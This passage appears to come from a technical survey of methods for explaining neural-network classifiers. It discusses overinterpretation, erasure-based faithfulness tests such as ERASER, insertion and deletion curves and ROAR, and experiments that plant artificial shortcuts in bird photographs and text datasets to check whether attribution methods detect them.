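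Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. To check that people could not recognise these parts, they showed four participants pixel subsets from 100 CIFAR-10 images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. Given only the 5% of pixels that backward selection had kept longest, the participants named the right class 19.2% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half of them. People get about 94% on whole images. The test shows that people do not readily recognise the subsets, but the participants had no practice with such images, so it does not show whether people could learn to recognise them.

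The panda subset resembles the patient with both a tag and a lesion. If bamboo is enough for a confident answer, the network can use bamboo as evidence. The panda itself may also be enough, in which case this decision did not depend on the bamboo. The researchers found only one subset for each CIFAR-10 image, so those results do not show whether a second subset covered the animal or vehicle.

### Does retraining answer the objection?

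Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to altered images applies especially strongly here. No photograph in the training data had 95% of its pixels blanked out, so the network's confidence in such an image may be a poor guide to how it handles an ordinary one. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) warn in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out pixels can itself bias the search for a model's faults.

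Carter and colleagues replied with a retraining experiment. They reduced every training and test image in CIFAR-10 to the 5% of pixels that backward selection had kept longest, then trained new networks on the sparse training images alone, so that sparse images were normal inputs for these networks. A ResNet18 trained this way classified 94.96% of the sparse test images correctly, compared with 95.17% for the same type of network on whole images. When the researchers chose the 5% at random, accuracy was only 51.27%. They concluded that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns in the benchmark and that the result was not a quirk of overconfident networks.

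But the pattern of kept and hidden pixels might convey the class, rather than the pixels themselves. A network chose which pixels to keep in every image, including the test images, to support the class it predicted. Its choices could therefore reveal its prediction, a problem known as label encoding. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that the choice of words in a rationale can do the same. The researchers used the predicted class instead of the true label, which keeps the true label from leaking where the selecting network was wrong. But the prediction can still leak, and a prediction that is right 95% of the time is nearly as informative as the true label.

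The researchers' own results allow a test. They also trained each type of network on pixels that another type had selected. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each new network classified correctly:

| Training and test images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 |
| 5% of pixels, selected by ResNet20 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
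| 5% of pixels, selected by ResNet18 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| 5% of pixels, selected by VGG16 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

The large ResNet18 is clearly more accurate than the much smaller ResNet20 on whole images, but accuracy on the sparse images depends on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on which network is trained on them. A ResNet20 is more accurate when trained on the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 selected than when trained on whole images, and a ResNet18 loses its advantage when trained on pixels that a ResNet20 selected. Carter and colleagues take the good results across different types of network as evidence that the patterns are not specific to one model. The table is at least as consistent with the new networks recovering the selecting network's answers, including its mistakes.

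Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show how much the choice of pixels alone can reveal about an image's class. They used several attribution methods to mark the important pixels of CIFAR-10 images, then trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. It identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for whole images. They did not test backward selection, so we can't assume the same figure for Carter and colleagues' subsets, but the same check would show how much of the 94.96% comes from the mask. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the same weakness in tests that retrain a model after removing pixels.

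Random selection cannot leak a prediction, so it gives a cleaner measure of what sparse pixels contain. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on a random 10% of the pixels was right 64.5% of the time, not far below the 71.4% for selected pixels. Random pixels did slightly better, at 85.4% against 83.7%, when an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's top five guesses. Networks can learn a lot from sparse images, but they don't need a shortcut to do so, because 10% of an ImageNet picture is nearly 9,000 pixels, which hold about as much detail as a small thumbnail if they are spread evenly.

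Retraining also doesn't show how the original network classifies a whole image. The ResNet networks trained on selected pixels classified only about 21% of whole images correctly, and the VGG16 about 42%. Carter and colleagues point out that whole images are unlike the images these networks were trained on, and that the retrained networks may rely on different features from the original. The pixel subsets also transferred poorly between networks trained on whole images. One ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own sparse test images correctly, but another ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting point, classified only 25.8% of them correctly.

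Still, the original networks are highly confident about images that people can barely recognise, which is a fault in itself. It may also be connected to ordinary errors, because the subsets were consistently smaller for images that the networks had misclassified. Randomly blanking out a fifth of the pixels during both training and testing made the subsets larger. It also raised the ResNet18's accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%, but lowered its accuracy on normal ones by about one percentage point. The experiments do not establish that a network shown an intact photograph of a panda relies on the bamboo. Showing that would require editing the photograph, as was done when the tag was removed from the horse pictures.

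### Networks trained to give short reasons

Another response to the objection is to accustom the network to partly hidden images from the start. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, train networks that output a prediction and a sufficient reason for it together. They distinguish three meanings of "sufficient", according to what happens to the features outside the reason:

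- **Baseline:** the prediction stays the same when a fixed value, such as black, replaces them.
- **Probabilistic:** it stays the same with high probability when random values replace them.
- **Robust:** it stays the same for every change to them within a set limit.

The choice of replacement values makes a large difference. On handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues tested the subsets that backward selection found for an ordinary network. The prediction stayed the same in 90.7% of cases when the pixels outside the subset were given random values, but in only 46.1% when they were made black.

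Their own method runs each image through the network twice. The first run gives a prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the pixels that score at least 0.5 form the reason. The second run keeps those pixels and changes the others. Training then minimises

L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

where L_pred penalises wrong predictions, L_faith penalises a second prediction that differs from the first, and L_card penalises long reasons. The weights λ and ξ control the trade-off. Without the penalty on length, the network could simply select the whole image.

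The reasons take a fraction of a millisecond to produce, compared with more than four minutes per ImageNet image for backward selection. For robust sufficiency on ImageNet, they covered 0.46% of the image on average and held in 80.9% of cases. Backward selection on an ordinary network gave even smaller subsets, covering 0.15% of the image, which held in 77.3% of cases. The network that produces the reasons was less accurate than an ordinary one, by 4.7% on ImageNet and about 2% on CIFAR-10. For reviews and other text, the drop was below 1%, but the reasons were long. When random words replaced the rest of a film review, the reason had to include half of the review.

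These reasons describe a network that has learned to make them sufficient, which limits what they can show about any other network. When the hidden pixels were filled with random values, the digit classifier's reasons averaged 0.65% of the image, about five of its 784 pixels, and preserved the prediction 99.1% of the time. Five pixels are very few for recognising a handwritten digit, and the same network both selects them and classifies the image from them, so label encoding is possible here too.

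The training also does not favour reasons that include a shortcut. For a patient with both a tag and a lesion, a reason containing either one would satisfy L_faith, and L_card would be lower for whichever took up fewer pixels. Robust reasons can leave out the tag even when it is the only thing the classifier uses. In Bassan and colleagues' experiments, no pixel outside the reason could change by more than 0.12. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a white tag stays almost white under every permitted change, so the classifier can still detect it and the prediction stays the same. A reason that omits the tag then counts as sufficient, so a sufficient reason is no longer guaranteed to reveal the bias behind a decision.

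## Removing words and pixels to test an explanation

Darwiche and Hirth derived the correct reasons for the admissions classifier's decisions, but nobody can do this for most models in use. Researchers usually run erasure tests instead, which remove or keep the selected evidence. These tests are easy to run, but their results are hard to interpret.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual measures for text come from a benchmark. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Agreement with those markings measures plausibility, so they added two measures of faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text x, and let r be the words that the explanation selects:

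comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model became less confident without the selected words, and low sufficiency, meaning those words were enough for the prediction.

Suppose a model reads the review "A slow start, but superb acting and a moving finale" and gives "positive" a probability of 0.90. With made-up probabilities, three explanations might score as follows:

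| Selected words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, moving | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| superb | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.94 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.75 |

The first explanation does well on both measures. Its sufficiency is negative because the model is more confident about the two words alone than about the whole review, which also contains "slow". "Superb" is sufficient but not comprehensive, since "moving" still supports the prediction when "superb" is removed. "Slow" does poorly on both measures, and removing it makes the model more confident.

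Attribution methods score every word instead of selecting a few, so DeYoung and colleagues removed or kept the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They tested a film-review classifier based on BERT, a widely used language model. LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights (which the network uses to combine information from different words) and 0.058 for random words. LIME also had the best (lowest) sufficiency score, at 0.093, compared with 0.330 for random words.

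Attention weights agreed best with the words that people had marked, and LIME agreed only slightly better than chance, so different methods did best on plausibility and on erasure. Scores need to be compared with the random scores because the measures depend on the model as well as the explanation. On a dataset of medical trials, where the classifier was poor, no method had a comprehensiveness above 0.05.

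### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, researchers usually plot the model's output as they remove or add pixels step by step. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes two such curves. The deletion curve starts with the whole image and removes pixels from most to least important, so it should fall quickly. The insertion curve starts with a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so it should rise quickly. Each curve's score is the area under it, which is roughly the average probability over all the steps. If the probability is 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 after five evenly spaced insertions, the score is 0.68.

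The same method can score well on one curve and badly on the other. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) compared more than a dozen methods on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. For the network VGG16, integrated gradients had the best deletion score, 0.039, and the worst insertion score, 0.098. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to mark coarse regions, had a worse deletion score, 0.102, but a better insertion score, 0.453.

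The likely reason is the shape of the heatmaps. Integrated gradients tend to mark scattered pixels. Deleting these leaves holes all over the image, which can disrupt a network's prediction whether or not the pixels mattered, and inserting them produces dots on a blank background. Grad-CAM marks whole regions, so inserting its pixels soon gives the network something like an ordinary piece of a photograph.

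### Redundant cues

These tests can mislead because a model may have several cues for the same answer. In the film review, removing "superb" lowers the probability by 0.06, and suppose that removing "moving" alone lowers it by 0.05. Removing both lowers it by 0.65. Removing one word at a time would therefore make both words seem unimportant. Similarly, when a patient also has a lesion, erasing the tag does not reveal whether the model relies on it.

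The usual way to handle redundant cues is to remove evidence in groups, as comprehensiveness and the deletion curve do. This works if the explanation ranks all the redundant cues highly. If it includes only one of them, its comprehensiveness will be low even though that selection is correct. Sufficiency helps because a single cue such as "superb" can score well on it.

Testing every possible group of words is rarely practical, since even the ten-word review has 1,023 of them. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) could check every group only for short texts, typically of ten words or fewer. For longer texts, they typically allowed each method about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. Trying random groups and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A local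 search did better still. It started from ten random groups and repeatedly made small changes, keeping those that improved the score.

Searching in this way finds redundant cues that a ranking can miss. But it optimises the explanation for the same score that researchers then use to judge it, so a high score is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

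Sundararajan and colleagues' worry about altered images applies to every test so far. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious the problem is. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs correctly classified 76.7% of intact images but only 0.5% of the altered ones. A new ResNet-50 trained on altered images classified 63.5% of them correctly. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because the altered images were so different from its training images.

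They proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the result with removing pixels at random, or in the order given by an edge detector, neither of which depends on the model.

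A larger drop in accuracy is supposed to indicate a better explanation method. ROAR assumes that if a new network can't recover the lost accuracy, the missing pixels held information that the original network used.

Hooker and colleagues first checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones at the top. When they removed features in this order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking wrongly looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features had been removed.

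They then tested 18 methods on three image datasets, training five networks for each setting. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than random removal and often worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both make 15 noisy copies of an image and compute a heatmap for each. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the original scores.

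These two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker ones removed scattered pixels. This may partly explain their success, because a network can often reconstruct a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a missing object. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry heatmaps, so the failure of integrated gradients in this test does not prove that they mark the wrong parts of an image.

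### Retraining may find a different cue

ROAR also replaces the model being explained. Consider a classifier that reads only the hospital tag, although lesions in the images would predict disease almost as well. A faithful heatmap marks only the tag. After researchers remove the tag and retrain, the new network learns to use the lesions and accuracy hardly changes, so ROAR gives the correct heatmap a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR as an indicator of how well a method identifies the key features of a dataset, unlike tests of a particular model.

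*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also use the positions of the missing pixels, a cue the old network never had. Rong and colleagues' experiment with masks alone shows how much these positions can reveal.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. For redundant cues, they recommend removing more and more pixels and looking for a sharp drop in accuracy when the last copy of the information disappears.

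The first reply is reasonable when accuracy falls more than it does under random removal. The second doesn't help with the tag, because a faithful heatmap of a classifier that ignores lesions need not rank the lesion second, so the lesion may be among the last things removed. ROAR is least reliable at identifying a correct explanation when several features predict the label, which is often the case when one of them is a shortcut.

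### Training on masked inputs

Another solution is to train the model on inputs with missing evidence, then test that same model. Hase and colleagues take this approach because they think the usual objection to unfamiliar inputs is incomplete. If a particular trained model becomes less confident when words are removed, the removal clearly caused the drop. What the model would have done if such inputs were familiar is a question about a different model.

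Their own objection is that a model's response to an unfamiliar input depends largely on its starting weights and training settings. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher then tests the importance of each word by replacing it with BERT's mask symbol. Every altered input is now the same lone symbol, which never appeared in the training for this task. The importance scores therefore depend largely on those weights and settings, whereas people who read an explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned from the data.

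Hase and colleagues therefore add a second copy of each training text, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points. On texts with words missing, the models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than models trained without the added copies. Because the kept words are random, the pattern of gaps can't reveal the label, as it can under ROAR.

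Hase and colleagues searched random selections for the most comprehensive explanation. The best score they found was up to 24 points lower for the specially trained models than for ordinary ones. They think high scores are easier to reach with ordinary models because some unfamiliar inputs push the model's confidence close to 0 or 1.

Even the ranking of the methods could change depending on how the model was trained. Anchors is a method that looks for words that almost always preserve the prediction. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it had better sufficiency than LIME for ordinary models (11.9 points against 20.0, where lower is better) but worse sufficiency for the specially trained models (31.0 against 27.1).

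These results support the objection, but the remedy applies only to models trained in this way, so it cannot make a removal test fair for a model that a hospital already uses. It may also change the behavior being explained, because training a model to answer from a few random words encourages it to learn several redundant cues instead of relying on one.

Some language models learn from masked text from the beginning. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that learns by restoring randomly masked words. The proportion of masked words varies from none to all, so a missing word is an ordinary input. They call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions:

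- **Validity:** training prepared the model for the altered inputs that define the explanation.
- **Agreement:** the explanation's scores predict, within a set tolerance, how much the output changes when someone makes the alteration.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap includes the effect of all its interpretability features, not just masking, so a language model can support fair removal tests without performing much worse.

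Masked training provides validity, but agreement needs a separate check. Madsen and colleagues score the words of a prompt using integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline. This method uses blends of a mask and a word, while training presents only one or the other. Masked training also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. They define a word's importance as the change in output when that word alone is absent, so "superb" and "moving" would still both look unimportant.

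### The same output by a different route

A familiar-looking input can still mislead if the model reaches the same answer in a different way. Zhang and McMillan tested this by optimising heatmaps directly for the insertion score. Their method adjusts a series of nested masks, each keeping a set share of the image, to maximise the model's output for the predicted class. The resulting heatmaps had the highest insertion scores in the study but were noisy and fragmented.

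To find out whether the network was processing the selected pixels as it had processed the whole photograph, they looked at its internal channels, each of which responds to a particular pattern:

1. Run the whole photograph through the network.
2. Switch off the channel whose loss lowers the predicted probability most, and repeat until the probability has fallen below half its original value.
3. Keep all of these channels switched off and calculate the insertion score again.

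If the selected pixels work through the same channels as the whole photograph, most of the insertion score should disappear. The table shows the results for two networks on ImageNet, including heatmaps made with a correction called ClipGrad:

| Heatmaps | VGG16: insertion score | VGG16: share remaining | ResNet50: insertion score | ResNet50: share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 39% | 0.563 | 43% |
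| Optimised for insertion | 0.729 | 79% | 0.849 | 82% |
| Optimised with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 36% | 0.590 | 42% |

The optimised heatmaps kept about four fifths of their score without the channels that had supported the original prediction. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method, so Grad-CAM's score dropped because of which channels were lost, not how many. In another test, Zhang and McMillan gave the optimiser a completely black image, and it still produced patterns that made convolutional networks predict the requested class in at least 92.8% of cases.

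ClipGrad blocks any optimisation step that would push the network's internal activity further from its activity on the whole photograph. The version in the table reduced the success rate on black images to 0.1%. It also removed most of the gain in insertion score, which suggests that much of that gain came from such shifts in activity.

Rerouting could cause a false alarm in a search for shortcuts. An explanation optimised for the score could select the bamboo in a photograph of a panda, even if the network had recognised the animal. Carter and colleagues' backward selection also searches for pixels that keep confidence high, so the same check would be useful for the subsets it finds.

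The check has its own weaknesses. Switching off channels can put the network in an internal state that never occurs naturally, which recreates the problem of unfamiliar inputs inside the network. The check also could not single out the optimised heatmaps on a vision transformer, where Zhang and McMillan masked image patches instead of channels. Those heatmaps kept 45% of their score, and two established methods kept slightly more.

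### Randomising the weights

Researchers can also test an explanation without removing any words or pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. They assumed that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are gone.

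Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their heatmaps changed when the network's weights were randomized. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Methods like these can't reveal a shortcut, because their heatmaps would look much the same whether or not the network had learned one.

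The result for integrated gradients was less clear. With several layers randomised, a person could still make out the bird in the heatmap, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original pattern. Integrated gradients multiply by the input, so the outline of the picture appears regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone judging by eye could mistake such a heatmap for a real explanation. They found the same problem in networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

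*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a heatmap may highlight it whether or not the network has been trained. The paper instead uses pictures with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and it passed the modified check. Failing the original check is therefore a reason to doubt a method, but it doesn't prove that the method's heatmaps never depend on the model. Passing shows that a heatmap depends on the weights, but the heatmap may still mark the wrong evidence.

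### What a good score leaves open

These tests use the word "faithful" for different properties. Sarpong and Commey list several definitions that are not equivalent, and the film review shows how they can conflict. Suppose one explanation gives "superb" a score of 0.33 and "moving" 0.32, while another gives them 0.06 and 0.05. Three tests could compare them:

- **Do the scores add up to the total effect?** Removing both words lowers the probability by 0.65, so the first explanation passes and the second fails.
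- **Do they predict the effect of removing each word alone?** The second is exactly right, and the first is wrong by 0.27 for each word.
- **How large is the average squared error over many removals?** This measure is called infidelity. If the test removes "superb", "moving" and both equally often, the error is 0.049 for the first explanation and 0.097 for the second. If it only ever removes single words, the second has no error at all.

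No pair of scores can pass all three, because the effect of each word depends on whether the other is present. Sarpong and Commey also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly and that the best method by one measure is often the worst by another. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore needs to include which measure was used, how much evidence was removed, and what replaced it.

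Even an explanation that did well on every measure would not identify a shortcut by itself. If removing the metal token from an X-ray lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia from 0.90 to 0.20, the comprehensiveness is 0.70. Removing a cloudy patch of lung from another image could give the same score, because the calculation uses only the model's outputs, while whether a cue is spurious depends on the task.

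Comparing erasure scores with people's markings can suggest where to look for spurious correlations. If removing a word changes the output a lot but no annotator marked it, the model may be using evidence that people would reject, or a legitimate clue that the annotators overlooked. If the word were a director's name, for example, someone would still have to check whether it is evidence about the film under review or only reflects which reviews went into the training data.

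## Shortcuts planted in bird photographs and reviews

Erasure tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. If researchers plant a shortcut in the data, they do know it, but only if the model relies on that shortcut.

Models differ in which cues they pick up. *SwordBench* (2026) overlays words on ImageNet photographs as watermarks. The words misled classifiers built on CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text, but not those built on DINOv2, which learned from images alone. A heatmap that doesn't highlight the watermark could therefore be accurate for one model and inaccurate for another.

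### Reassigning the labels

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, force a model to use the cue by making everything else in the input less informative. For a watermark on X-rays, the procedure would be:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r, and switch it to the opposite label otherwise.
2. Add the watermark to every image whose new label is positive.
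3. Train a model on the result and measure its accuracy on new images altered in the same way.

A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

If r is 0.8, even a model that reads the lungs perfectly will agree with only 80% of the new labels, so any higher accuracy must come from the watermark. If r is 0.5, the new labels are random, and the lungs carry no information about them.

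A model could beat the bound by luck, but with r at 0.5 and 200 test images, the chance of reaching 95% without using the watermark is less than one in 10^43.

The next step is to measure how much of the explanation falls on the cue. If s_i is the score that an attribution method gives to feature i, the attribution percentage of a region F is

Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |s_i| / Σ_{all i} |s_i|

For a nearly perfect model trained with r at 0.5, the cue's region should receive close to 100% of the attribution. A heatmap of random scores would give the region a percentage equal to its share of the image. The 100% target is slightly strict, because high accuracy proves that the model's decisions depend on the cue, but other pixels may still shift the model's confidence a little.

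The region has to include places where a mark could have been but is not. Suppose positive images have a watermark on the top edge and negative images have one on the bottom edge. A model can classify an image as negative because its top edge is empty. A heatmap that highlights the empty top edge is then correct, even though the only watermark is at the bottom. Zhou and colleagues therefore count, in every image, all the places that any planted cue could alter, and call this the joint effective region.

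### One hundred bird classifiers

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues chose pairs of bird species that a network often confused, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, and collected 1,200 new photographs of each species. They trained 100 networks from scratch, each on a random pair of species and one of five artefacts:

- blurring around the outside of the image
- a darker centre
- a stripe with shifted colours
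- a stripe of random noise
- a watermark made up of "IMG" and four digits, at a random position within a rectangle

The researchers assigned the labels at random and added the artefact only to the positive images. Of the 100 networks, 70% were more than 95% accurate, which was possible only by using the artefact. They explained these networks with gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

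No method consistently gave the artefact close to 100% of the attribution. SHAP did best, giving it an average of 69% when the artefact's region covered 40% of the image. Random scores would have given it 40%, so SHAP's result was slightly less than halfway between that of a random heatmap and a perfect one.

The methods were often better at detecting a watermark when its presence was the evidence than when its absence was. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks learn to detect the watermark and default to the negative class when they do not find one. Absence is also harder for LIME to test, because it can cover part of an image to hide a watermark but cannot easily add one. A heatmap is therefore more likely to mislead people about why a network made a negative prediction than a positive one.

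As a network becomes more accurate during training, it must rely more on the artefact, so the attribution percentage should rise. It rose consistently only for SHAP with the watermark. SHAP also gave more attribution to watermarks in larger type. The opposite would be more useful for finding shortcuts in practice, because people need the most help with cues that are hard to see.

When r is between 0.5 and 1, the network can use the bird as well as the artefact, so there is no single correct percentage. Shapley's method, on which SHAP is based, still gives a minimum for a perfectly accurate network. With neither source of information, accuracy is 0.5. With the bird alone, it is at most r, and with the artefact it is 1. The artefact therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least 1 − r if it comes second. The average of these is (1.5 − r)/2. Since the total gain is 0.5, the artefact's share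 is at least

1.5 − r

At r = 0.8, for example, the artefact should receive at least 70%. In 120 further networks, the percentage that SHAP gave to the watermark fell as r rose, as expected. The other artefacts showed no such trend, even with SHAP. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the minimum describes the artefact's contribution to accuracy over a whole dataset, while SHAP divides up the output for a single image.

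### Articles in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues used the same approach to test attention weights and rationales on 12,000 beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, which made the articles the only words that predicted the label.

A network with attention classified over 97% of the reviews correctly. It gave 8.6% of its attention to the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, so the attention weights hardly distinguished them from the rest of the text. Over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention.

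The network's design is a likely explanation. It processes the whole review in both directions before it applies attention, so its representation of a neighbouring word can already contain information about the article. The network may well have used the articles by attending to other words. In that case, the attention weights accurately describe one step of the calculation but are a poor guide to which words mattered.

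In a harder test, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the uninformative ones in the first half received about the same. Results varied widely between runs. One network attended only to the informative articles, but not after the researchers retrained it.

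Rationales did much better when all the articles were informative. Zhou and colleagues trained two kinds of select-then-predict model to select between 7% and 15% of the words. All but one of the models selected the articles almost perfectly. The other mostly selected the first few words of each review, which usually included an article.

When half of the articles were uninformative, the rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles. But the model trained with reinforcement learning, the method Lei and colleagues had used, missed some informative articles and selected uninformative ones instead. The predictor must have ignored the uninformative articles, since they carried no information about the label, but a reader would naturally assume that they had influenced the decision. A rationale therefore limits which words the predictor can use without showing which of them it did use.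 This problem is separate from the possibility that the selection itself encodes the label.

### Three word shortcuts

The beer reviews had no meaningful labels left, whereas a real classifier usually learns a shortcut alongside the intended task. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, reproduced this situation by adding artificial examples to ordinary datasets. They used short film-review sentences, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They planted three kinds of shortcut, all made from invented words, or tokens, that never appeared in the original data:

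- **Single token:** one token indicates the first class and another indicates the second.
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens indicate the class only if a third token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the class.

The last two resemble a shortcut that other researchers had found in film-review classifiers, which largely ignored the rest of the text when a review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" indicates a negative review only when it appears with the other words in the right order.

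To make an artificial example, Bastings and colleagues copied a random text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the shortcut. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a token on its own did not predict the label.

They then verified that the model relied on the shortcut in two steps:

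1. The model should classify almost every text correctly in a test set where all the texts contain the shortcut. The lowest accuracy was 99.7%.
2. A model of the same type that learned only from the original data should do no better than chance on the same test set. These models all scored 50%.

The second step ensures that other words in the test texts don't reveal the answer. Setting r to 0.5 serves the same purpose in the bird experiment. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the models had learned the shortcut and could still do the original task.

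Developers tend to look at the top of a ranking, so Bastings and colleagues measured precision at k. For a shortcut with k tokens, this is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, averaged over all the texts. They also measured rank, which is how far down the ranking a reader must go to find every shortcut token. If the shortcut is an ordered pair and an explanation ranks one of its tokens first and the other 20th, the explanation's precision at 2 is 0.5 and its rank is 20.

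### Gradients on two kinds of network

Bastings and colleagues compared attribution methods on BERT and on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Both represent each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, and researchers have to reduce it to a single score. The gradient norm measures the size of this list. Gradient times input multiplies each number in the gradient by the corresponding number for the word and adds the results.

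The table shows precision at k, averaged over the three datasets. It uses the best general settings for integrated gradients and LIME.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
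| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On BERT, the gradient norm scored 0.99 or higher in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Its lowest score was 0.87, for the token in context in long film reviews. On the LSTM, it scored about 0.5 in six of the nine, all with two-token shortcuts. A method that always finds one token and misses the other would also score 0.5. For the token in context in Wikipedia comments, a reader would have to go down the ranking to the 26th word on average to find both tokens.

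Gradient times input showed the opposite pattern, finding the single token every time on the LSTM but less than half the time on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the gradient norm works better on BERT because connections that skip layers make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

Small choices in a method's setup also made a large difference. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient, instead of taking their overall size, reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. For a single token in long film reviews, integrated gradients scored 0.59 on BERT with a baseline of zeros and 0.99 with a baseline of BERT's mask token. Claims about whether integrated gradients can find shortcuts are therefore hard to interpret without such details.

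These results come from one training run per model, so small differences are not reliable, but the contrast between BERT and the LSTM is far too large to dismiss. An explanation can get a perfect score by marking both tokens of an ordered pair without showing that their order matters. A developer would have to work that out by comparing many texts or editing them.

### When the model has another way to the answer

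Both experiments made other evidence useless wherever they tested the shortcut. Earlier tests with planted cues did not always do this.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed birds against sky and dogs against bamboo forest. Their network correctly classified 97% of the backgrounds with no animal, so it had learned to use the background. They considered a heatmap ideal if it marked only the background.

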